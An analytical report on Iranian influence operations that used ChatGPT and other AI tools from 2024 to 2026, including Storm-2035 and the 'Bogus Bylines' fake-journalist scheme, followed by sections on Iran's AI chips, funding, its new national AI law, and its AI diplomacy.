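### Storm-2035 and the missing audience, 2024 and 2025

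Anthropic's report also covered state propaganda, which American AI companies had been finding on their systems since 2024. That May, OpenAI reported stopping five influence operations, which are coordinated attempts to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them. Two came from Russia and one each from China, Iran and Israel.

OpenAI rates such operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, now an OpenAI investigator, devised for the Brookings Institution in 2020. A category 1 operation stays on one platform and within its own circle of accounts. A category 2 operation either uses several platforms without real people spreading its content, or spreads a little on a single platform. A category 4 operation has moved from social media into the mainstream press, and a category 6 operation has provoked a policy response or a risk of violence. None of the first five operations rated above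 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). Nimmo told Michigan Public (2024) that AI could produce more text and better translations, but operators still had to get the content in front of people "in a way that seems credible".

That August OpenAI banned accounts belonging to Storm-2035, Microsoft's name for an Iranian operation that ran fake news sites. OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024) lists five sites, including Savannah Time and Westland Sun. Some of the sites posed as progressive and others as conservative. The operators used ChatGPT to write articles for the sites, typically of 700 to 900 words. They also produced short comments in English and Spanish for one Instagram account and more than a dozen X accounts, partly by asking ChatGPT to reword other users' posts. Some of the accounts supported Donald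 Trump and others Kamala Harris. Their main subjects were the war in Gaza, Israel's presence at the Olympics and the US election. They also posted about beauty and fashion, perhaps to look ordinary.

Most of the posts drew few or no likes, shares or comments, and OpenAI put the operation at the low end of category 2. After Microsoft exposed the network, one operator asked ChatGPT for an article arguing that the exposure proved Iranian cyber operations had more impact than Russian or Chinese ones, according to OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024). OpenAI did not find the article online.

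OpenAI's *Iranian influence nexus* (February 2025) describes five more accounts. One was used to write French texts for a Storm-2035 site and English articles for a site linked to the International Union of Virtual Media (IUVM), an Iranian network that Reuters had exposed in 2018. Researchers had treated Storm-2035 and IUVM as separate. The shared account suggests that at least one person worked for both, but it does not prove that the same organisation ran them. This operator also reworded ChatGPT's articles before publishing them, possibly to avoid detection. OpenAI could recognise the published versions only because it held the originals and could compare their meaning.

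Some of the accounts wrote propaganda only occasionally and more often asked ChatGPT to help with materials for teaching English and Spanish. Investigators had previously linked Iranian operations to people with a background in language teaching. In January 2025, the X account of al-Sarira, one of the websites, had 157 followers and followed 895 accounts.

By June 2025 the operation had become smaller. The operators wrote to ChatGPT in Persian and asked for tweets in English or Spanish, usually a dozen at a time, according to OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025). They posted the tweets while posing as people in the United States, Britain, Ireland and Venezuela. Many of the profile pictures showed young women with phones covering their faces, and some pictures seemed to come from Pinterest. One account that normally posted in English about Scotland switched to Spanish, probably by mistake. A typical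 tweet had 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments. OpenAI rated this activity category 1.

### War propaganda in 2026

Storm-2035 was still active when the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, and it survived a takedown by Meta early that year. Recorded Future reports that within 24 hours of the first strikes, the operation's accounts stopped posting about Scottish independence and the British monarchy and openly supported the Iranian government. Some accounts, with detailed life stories and AI-generated portraits, wrote posts that others liked and shared.

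Videos and images reached far more people than Storm-2035's tweets had. Cyabra, an Israeli company that looks for fake accounts, found 47 fake accounts whose AI-generated scenes of American military funerals, distressed soldiers and grieving families drew more than 40 million views. It thought hundreds of these videos came from only two or three prompts. Iranian diplomats posted AI-generated jokes about Trump under their own names and received nearly a billion views in 50 days, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a British research group. Because the diplomats did not hide who they were, this was ordinary state propaganda rather than an influence operation.

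The best-known videos, which showed Trump and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, as Lego figures, are harder to attribute. Their producer, Explosive Media, says it is an independent student group, but a representative told the BBC that the Iranian government was a "customer". Early videos seemed to carry the watermark of a foundation affiliated with the IRGC, though Explosive Media says the words in it were only the videos' title. Recorded Future thinks the state probably approved the messages, even if it did not make the videos.

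The spread of fake videos also made people doubt genuine ones. Iranian state television showed an AI-generated crowd of government supporters during the January protests. During the war, some people dismissed real pro-government gatherings in Tehran as AI-generated, including one recorded by a New York Times photographer.

Google's findings from 2026 are more about hacking than public opinion. In February, the company reported that APT42, a hacking group tied to the IRGC, had given Google's Gemini model a target's biography and asked for a persona or story that would get a reply. The hackers wanted to win the target's trust before sending malicious software.

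### Bogus Bylines

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had stopped another Iranian operation, which it called "Bogus Bylines". The operators had invented seven journalists, including Michael Harrison, Ervin B. Hoskins and Noah Lamington. They presented most of them as American freelancers but said Lamington lived in New Zealand. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under these names in about a dozen outlets. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), OpenAI described these as "small to medium outlets" that mostly covered international affairs.

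The operators wrote to ChatGPT in Persian, through VPNs that hid their location. They gave it an English draft and an outlet's submission guidelines and asked how well the two matched. After they accepted some of its suggested changes, ChatGPT wrote a covering email to the editor. They also had it write Harrison's professional biography. Several of the seven had social media profiles, so an editor who searched for the name would find earlier articles and an apparently real person. But Instagram's transparency page showed that Hoskins's account was based in Iran.

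The articles OpenAI identified appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, at an average of only about six a month, though the pace rose after the war began. A few people could have written that many without ChatGPT, so its main contribution was fluent English and a good fit with each outlet. Propagandists were also inventing journalists before they had chatbots. According to The Jerusalem Post (2026), OpenAI compared the seven invented journalists with "Alice Donovan", whom a Russian campaign had created by 2017.

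The earlier operations had failed because almost nobody followed the sites and accounts they published on. This one placed its articles in publications that already had an audience. One of them had nearly two million followers on Facebook, about 355,000 on X and more than 544,000 on Instagram. Some outlets promoted the articles on their own accounts, so readers saw them under a name they knew.

Mina recounts a Washington Post investigation into how one column by "Hoskins" reached the Port St. Joe Star, a weekly newspaper in Florida. The publisher, David Adlerstein, received it from PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied him with articles for years. He found it thoughtful and did not check who the author was. PeaceVoice said it had not known the author's identity either, and tightened its rules on AI-generated submissions. The other articles that ran on Daily Kos were easier to place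 because they appeared in its community section, where users can publish without the checks that staff articles go through.

The articles could mislead readers in a way that fact-checking would not have caught. Mina points out that a piece could make a fair criticism of American or Israeli policy and still deceive people about who had written it and why.

The operators also posted comments on social media, which did no better than Storm-2035's. The comments cast Washington as the aggressor and Iran as its victim standing up to pressure, and suggested that Israel was an unreliable ally, according to i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026). The operators also sent more than two dozen bursts of hostile replies in Persian to posts by Iran International, an opposition television channel based in Britain. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026),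 a German summary of OpenAI's findings, says that the comments usually got a few likes, many of them from the operation's own accounts. In their internal reports, the operators counted the views of the posts they had replied to as their own.

OpenAI gave the articles and the comments separate ratings:

| OpenAI's report | Activity | Response or reach | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Storm-2035: five sites, about a dozen X accounts, one Instagram account | few or no likes, shares or comments | low end of 2 |
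| February 2025 | Storm-2035 and IUVM: websites and X | one site's X account had 157 followers | low end of 2 |
| June 2025 | Storm-2035: X only | 150 to 350 views, no likes | 1 |
| October 2026 | Bogus Bylines: articles | about a dozen outlets, one with nearly two million Facebook followers | 4 |
| October 2026 | Bogus Bylines: comments | a few likes, many from its own accounts | 2 |

### How far to trust the companies' findings

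The rating of 4 reflects where the articles appeared, not how many people read them. The two million followers may not all have done so. The diplomats' posts received a billion views, but view counts do not measure whether anyone changed their mind, since people also watch videos that they find funny or already agree with.

AI companies have unusually good evidence of how an operation works because they can read the instructions operators typed. But each company sees only its own product. OpenAI had banned all the Bogus Bylines accounts by August 2026, yet an article appeared in October. Either an editor was slow to publish a piece submitted earlier, or the operators carried on without ChatGPT. The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents its cases as the most notable and novel, not as typical misuse, so they can't be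 used to estimate how common such operations are.

Evidence that an operation came from Iran is also stronger than evidence that the state ordered it. In June 2025, OpenAI called Storm-2035 only "likely" Iranian-linked. It could not say who was behind Bogus Bylines, but thought the operation resembled the work of firms that run opinion campaigns for paying clients. The name Michael Harrison had already come up when Meta stopped an Iranian influence campaign in March 2026, which suggests that the two operations are connected but does not identify the client.

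In August 2024, after Microsoft reported on Storm-2035 and Iranian hacking, Iran's mission to the UN said that the US presidential election was an internal matter in which Iran did not interfere. It added that Iran was the victim of many cyberattacks and that its capabilities were defensive.

Iranians have also been the targets of an AI influence operation. In October 2025 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, described a network of fake X accounts that spread an apparently AI-generated video of Israel's June strike on Tehran's Evin prison and urged Iranians to overthrow their government. *AI-Enabled Influence Operation Against Iran* (Schneier, 2025) quotes Citizen Lab's conclusion that the Israeli government or a subcontractor it closely supervised was most likely responsible.

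## Chips, the AI law and Iran's position at the UN, 2023 to 2026

The Iranian operators who wrote propaganda with ChatGPT needed little more than an internet connection and a VPN to hide their location. Training a comparable model in Iran would take thousands of specialised chips, and Filterwatch reports that sanctions keep the country from buying advanced ones. But the operators depended on OpenAI, which could close their accounts, and Ali Khamenei had warned his ministers about this kind of dependence.

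### Chips, money and electricity

The government is trying to obtain more chips and to make its own. In May 2025 a data centre with GPUs, the chips used for most AI work, began pilot operation at Pardis Technology Park, near Tehran. Sharif University had piloted a high-performance computing centre in 2013. Another project, Sahand, is meant to produce AI chips in Iran.

Only Sahand would free Iran from foreign suppliers, because a GPU centre needs imported chips to grow. Sahand is also much harder. Engineers can design a chip on a computer, but only a handful of factories in the world can make the most advanced ones, and none is in Iran. Filterwatch describes Sahand as under way and mentions no finished chip. It also does not say how many GPUs Pardis has, so its account does not show whether the centre added much to the 100 or 200 A100 chips that Mohammad Hadi Bokaei thought Iran had in 2024.

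Iran also looks to China and Russia for technology. Its 25-year cooperation programme with China mentions smart technologies and AI, and it has signed similar agreements with Russia. These agreements do not show that either country has delivered chips. The best-documented import is FindFace, a Russian software system that suppliers of the security services obtained. Filterwatch warns that Chinese and Russian products often come with surveillance built in, though Iran's security services had their own reasons to want FindFace.

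The state relies on a group of trusted private companies to build a National AI Platform, a set of shared Iranian AI services. Damatech works on text and is developing a language model for industry. Avir AI extracts information from scanned documents, Adin builds the layer that stores and manages data, and Targoman handles sales to companies and consumers. Matin Zhinou makes workplace safety tools and software that recognises faces and number plates. The police use number plates to enforce the hijab rule, but Filterwatch does not report that the police use Matin Zhinou's products.

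Iran's investment in AI is small by regional standards. In April 2025 the communications minister said it was less than $50 million. By his figures, the United Arab Emirates invested at least 28 times as much and Saudi Arabia about 400 times as much. The Saudi figure includes other digital infrastructure, so the gap in AI alone is probably narrower.

Some Iranian budget figures look larger than the minister's. The National Development Fund allocated 5.6 trillion tomans in loans to "knowledge-based" companies and planned another 1.5 trillion for 2025, while the vice presidency for science secured 4 trillion in that year's budget bill. At the open-market rate of July 2024, about 60,000 tomans to the dollar, the 5.6 trillion comes to $93 million. But the "knowledge-based" label officially covers many kinds of technology company, and an approved loan is not yet an investment in AI. The dollar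 values would also fall if the currency weakened. The vice presidency's 4 trillion tomans is worth less than $50 million at any rate above 80,000 to the dollar. Individual ministries each expected to spend 13 to 15 billion tomans, at most $250,000 at the 2024 rate, on an AI assistant for government work.

Filterwatch reports 452 AI companies in Iran, a number the head of the Iranian AI Association called negligible compared with 70,000 worldwide. That is about 0.6% of the total, for a country with roughly 1% of the world's people. Slow growth is a bigger problem than the number of companies. The Iranian sector grows by 3 to 4% a year, while the global sector grows by more than 20%. At those rates, Iran's sector would take about twenty years to double and the global sector less than four.

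A shortage of electricity also holds the industry back. GPU centres draw a lot of power day and night, and Iran's ageing grid already struggles. In a 2025 report, the data centre body IDCA named limited power supply as the main reason Iran might fall behind its neighbours in AI. The 88-day internet blackout that began in January 2026 would have hindered the industry too, since AI developers everywhere depend on code and research downloaded from abroad.

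### The organization that parliament brought back

Rival bodies were already planning AI policy when the National AI Organization opened in July 2024. Under President Raisi, Reshad Hosseini had become secretary of an AI and robotics headquarters, with the task of drawing up a technology roadmap, according to Recorded Future. In August 2024, the headquarters released a 23-page programme with 15 areas of work, to be used until the government decided on a final structure.

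On 13 May 2025 Pezeshkian's government shelved the organization and approved a Headquarters for the Development of AI Technology under the vice president for science. Parliament responded within days by backing the outline of a National AI Bill that would restore the organization. Filterwatch dates that vote to 17 May. *AI on the Legal Balance*, a comparison of AI law in five jurisdictions by the Iranian legal scholar Farajpour and the American philosopher Gunkel, dates it to 16 May. The later date is more likely because 16 May was a Friday, Iran's weekly day of rest.

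The bill then went to parliament's industries and mines committee. In September 2025 its backers said it would create structures for developing, regulating and overseeing AI (TV BRICS, *Iran’s parliament drafts national AI bill to regulate and accelerate development*, 2025). On 15 October members approved a national steering council chaired by the president, and on 26 October they approved the organization itself. In July 2026 some articles still needed a second reading.

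Al-Alam (2026), the Arabic-language channel of Iran's state broadcaster, reported on 13 September that the speaker of parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, had sent the law to Pezeshkian to carry out. The Guardian Council had approved it. The law has twelve articles and eight additional clauses. Its second article establishes the National AI Organization, an independent body under the president's supervision, and a secretariat for the steering council to organise and develop AI in the country.

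| Body | When | Who created it | Who oversees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Organization (first version) | June 2024 | Supreme Council of the Cultural Revolution | the president |
| Headquarters for the Development of AI Technology | May 2025 | Pezeshkian's government | the vice president for science |
| National AI Organization (second version) | September 2026 | parliament, by law | the president |

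The same article requires the organization to use existing facilities, funds and staff. That addresses the complaint that Iran cannot afford another agency, but the organization's managers will have to take people and budgets from other institutions, whose officials may resist. The headquarters under the vice president for science is an obvious source.

Filterwatch attributes the changes of 2024 and 2025 to "deep internal power struggles". The organizations' legal status also helps explain them. The Supreme Council founded the first organization by its own resolution, and the government worked around it. A government that wants to abolish the second will need parliament to change the law. Parliament's design follows Ali Khamenei's wish that the president supervise the organization directly.

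Good News Agency's *Iran to launch national artificial intelligence organization* reported that the October 2025 draft let the president appoint the organization's head and gave the organization three months after the law took effect to write its charter. If the final law kept that deadline, the charter was not due before mid-December 2026. On 2 December, Press TV's *Pezeshkian urges practical deployment of AI to boost productivity* (2026) reported the president's view that AI could lead to practical measures for raising productivity, a goal either body could pursue.

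### Rules that Iranian law lacked

Farajpour and Gunkel examined Iranian law as it stood in July 2026, two months before the new law. They found that the National AI Document was not legally binding and carried no penalties. They also rated Iran, the European Union, the United States, China and Canada on eleven criteria, each scored from zero to three. The European Union scored 30 out of 33, China 19, the United States and Canada 12 each, and Iran 5.

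Iran scored zero on six of the points: sorting AI systems by risk, criminal liability, transparency of automated decisions, audits, penalties and international coordination. It got one mark each for definitions, civil liability, an independent supervisor, privacy and public participation. The two scholars did the rating themselves, without a second independent rater, and gave every point the same weight. Their index measures how much binding law a country has, which is different from how well its AI industry does. The United States, for example, leads the world in AI but scored 12.

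The new law probably improves Iran's score only slightly. The scholars gave Iran one mark for a supervisor because parliament had approved an article founding the organization but the bill was not in force. Under the same rules, Iran would get two marks once the law takes effect and three once a working body can impose penalties. That would raise its total from 5 to 6 or 7, unless other articles fill the remaining gaps. The organization may also be a weak supervisor, because it has to promote AI and is independent of the ministries but not of the president.

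The missing rules could make it hard to get compensation for damage. Suppose a faulty AI program deletes a family's photographs. Under Iranian law, a person who directly destroys someone's property is liable even without fault, but a person who causes the loss indirectly usually pays only if at fault. Farajpour and Gunkel write that the courts have not made clear whether harm done by software can count as direct destruction. Judges mostly award compensation for material losses, and they may not count lost data as a material loss. The family would also have to prove that the program was defective and that the defect caused the loss, although only the developer knows how the program works.

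A European Union directive that member states must adopt by 9 December 2026 deals with each of these difficulties. It counts software as a product, makes the producer liable without proof of fault and covers the loss of private data. A court can order the company to disclose technical documents and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. Farajpour and Gunkel want Iran to adopt similar rules and make insurance compulsory for high-risk systems, as it is for drivers.

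The courts are among the state's most eager users of digital tools. The judiciary says it can find a convict's assets in about four minutes and that more than 85% of prisoners attend hearings electronically. Databases and video links can do these things without AI. Developers train a more advanced system, called Tenad, on more than 110 million court decisions to help judges find rulings that conflict with one another.

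Filterwatch argues that such training "guarantees" the software will repeat the biases of past judges. That is too strong for a tool that looks for contradictions, because it could also reveal that two courts had treated similar defendants differently. The risk is greater if the Supreme Court uses the software to grade lower courts, because judges might then copy the usual harsh sentence to protect their record. The judiciary also plans to "eliminate human intervention" in areas such as assigning cases to expert witnesses. Automatic assignment could make it harder to steer a case to a friendly expert, but defendants would need a right to challenge suspected errors, and Iranian law provided none specifically for automated decisions.

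Critics of the present system disagree about regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under lighter rules and official supervision. Farajpour and Gunkel recommend one run by the National AI Organization. Filterwatch fears that without independent scrutiny, companies would use sandboxes to introduce facial recognition and other surveillance tools. Farajpour and Gunkel would also ban mass facial recognition without consent or allow it only under strict judicial control. They write that Iran already uses facial recognition cameras without a specific law or supervisor, and that the lack of clear rules has led to uncontrolled surveillance.

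### Mojtaba Khamenei's message to the police

On 8 October 2026 Mojtaba Khamenei encouraged the police to use more AI. His message was for the annual week that honours the police, and Al-Manar (2026), the television channel of the Lebanese movement Hezbollah, published the full text in Arabic. In it he mostly praised the police for working through the wars of 2025 and 2026. He said officers carried on in the streets and in their vehicles when American and Israeli strikes hit their stations.

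Khamenei mentioned AI once, near the end. He wrote that strengthening the security forces' personnel, equipment and software would help the police do their work, and gave "the purposeful use of artificial intelligence in data analysis" as an example. He named no system and set no budget or deadline. The Persian-language site Gooya (2026) also summarised the passage as a call to strengthen the police, including with AI that analyses data. Press TV's *Leader hails Iran’s police for standing firm against enemy’s malicious blows* (2026) emphasised his praise for the police.

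The National's *Iran's supreme leader calls for greater use of AI to strengthen security* (2026) linked the message to Iran's efforts to add AI to its defence systems. Khamenei had called for AI in defence on another occasion, but this message concerns policing at home, and its one reference to AI does not mention weapons. The distinction matters to Iranians because the police already hold number plates and reports of women without headscarves, and FindFace can map whom a person meets. Software that combined these records could identify far more people than officers can by hand. However, "data analysis" could also mean ordinary police work, such as studying where burglaries happen.

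Khamenei justified stronger policing by describing security as one of God's greatest blessings and the basis of a calm and moral society. He told the police they could earn more public trust through their conduct. He did not mention limits on what they may do with people's data.

### AI diplomacy

Three weeks earlier, Iran had warned about the power that AI can give to those who control it. Press TV's *Iran warns AI could become apparatus of ‘invisible dictatorship’* (2026), published on 16 September, also reported Iranian concern about AI in warfare. The warning apparently came from the science minister at the Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, organised by UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. Press TV linked the warning to the war in Gaza and to the American and Israeli attacks on Iran.

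Iran has grounds to complain about the use of AI in war. The National reports that the United States has used AI in its attacks on Iran since February 2026, and Israel reportedly used AI in earlier killings on Iranian soil. But Iranian state television boasted in August of AI in missiles and drone swarms. The two positions are consistent if Iran thinks that its enemies will not give up such weapons and that it must match them. Iran could not object to all use of AI in war without also objecting to its own programme.

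The phrase "invisible dictatorship" is harder to reconcile with Iran's domestic policy. If it refers to foreign companies that shape what people read and believe, it fits Ali Khamenei's fear of technological dependence. But it also describes a government that uses software to identify people without their knowledge, as when a woman receives a warning because a camera recorded her in her car. The National AI Document forbids using AI to help some people dominate others, and this principle has no exception for the police. Iranian officials say they are protecting public order and religious values, which they consider different from domination.

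Iran's choice of international partners is more consistent. *Iran joins founding states of World AI Cooperation Organization* (Press TV, 31 July 2026) reported that the country had joined the China-backed body as a founding member. Joining is compatible with Ali Khamenei's warning against an international AI agency, because he feared rules written by others and a founding member can help write them. Membership also follows the National AI Document, which gives priority to cooperation with "aligned" countries.

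Even so, his argument about dependence applies as much to Chinese technology as to American. If Iranian companies come to rely on Chinese chips or models, China could cut them off or demand something in return for continued access. China would be a less hostile supplier than the United States, but Iran would still lack the self-reliance its strategy calls for.
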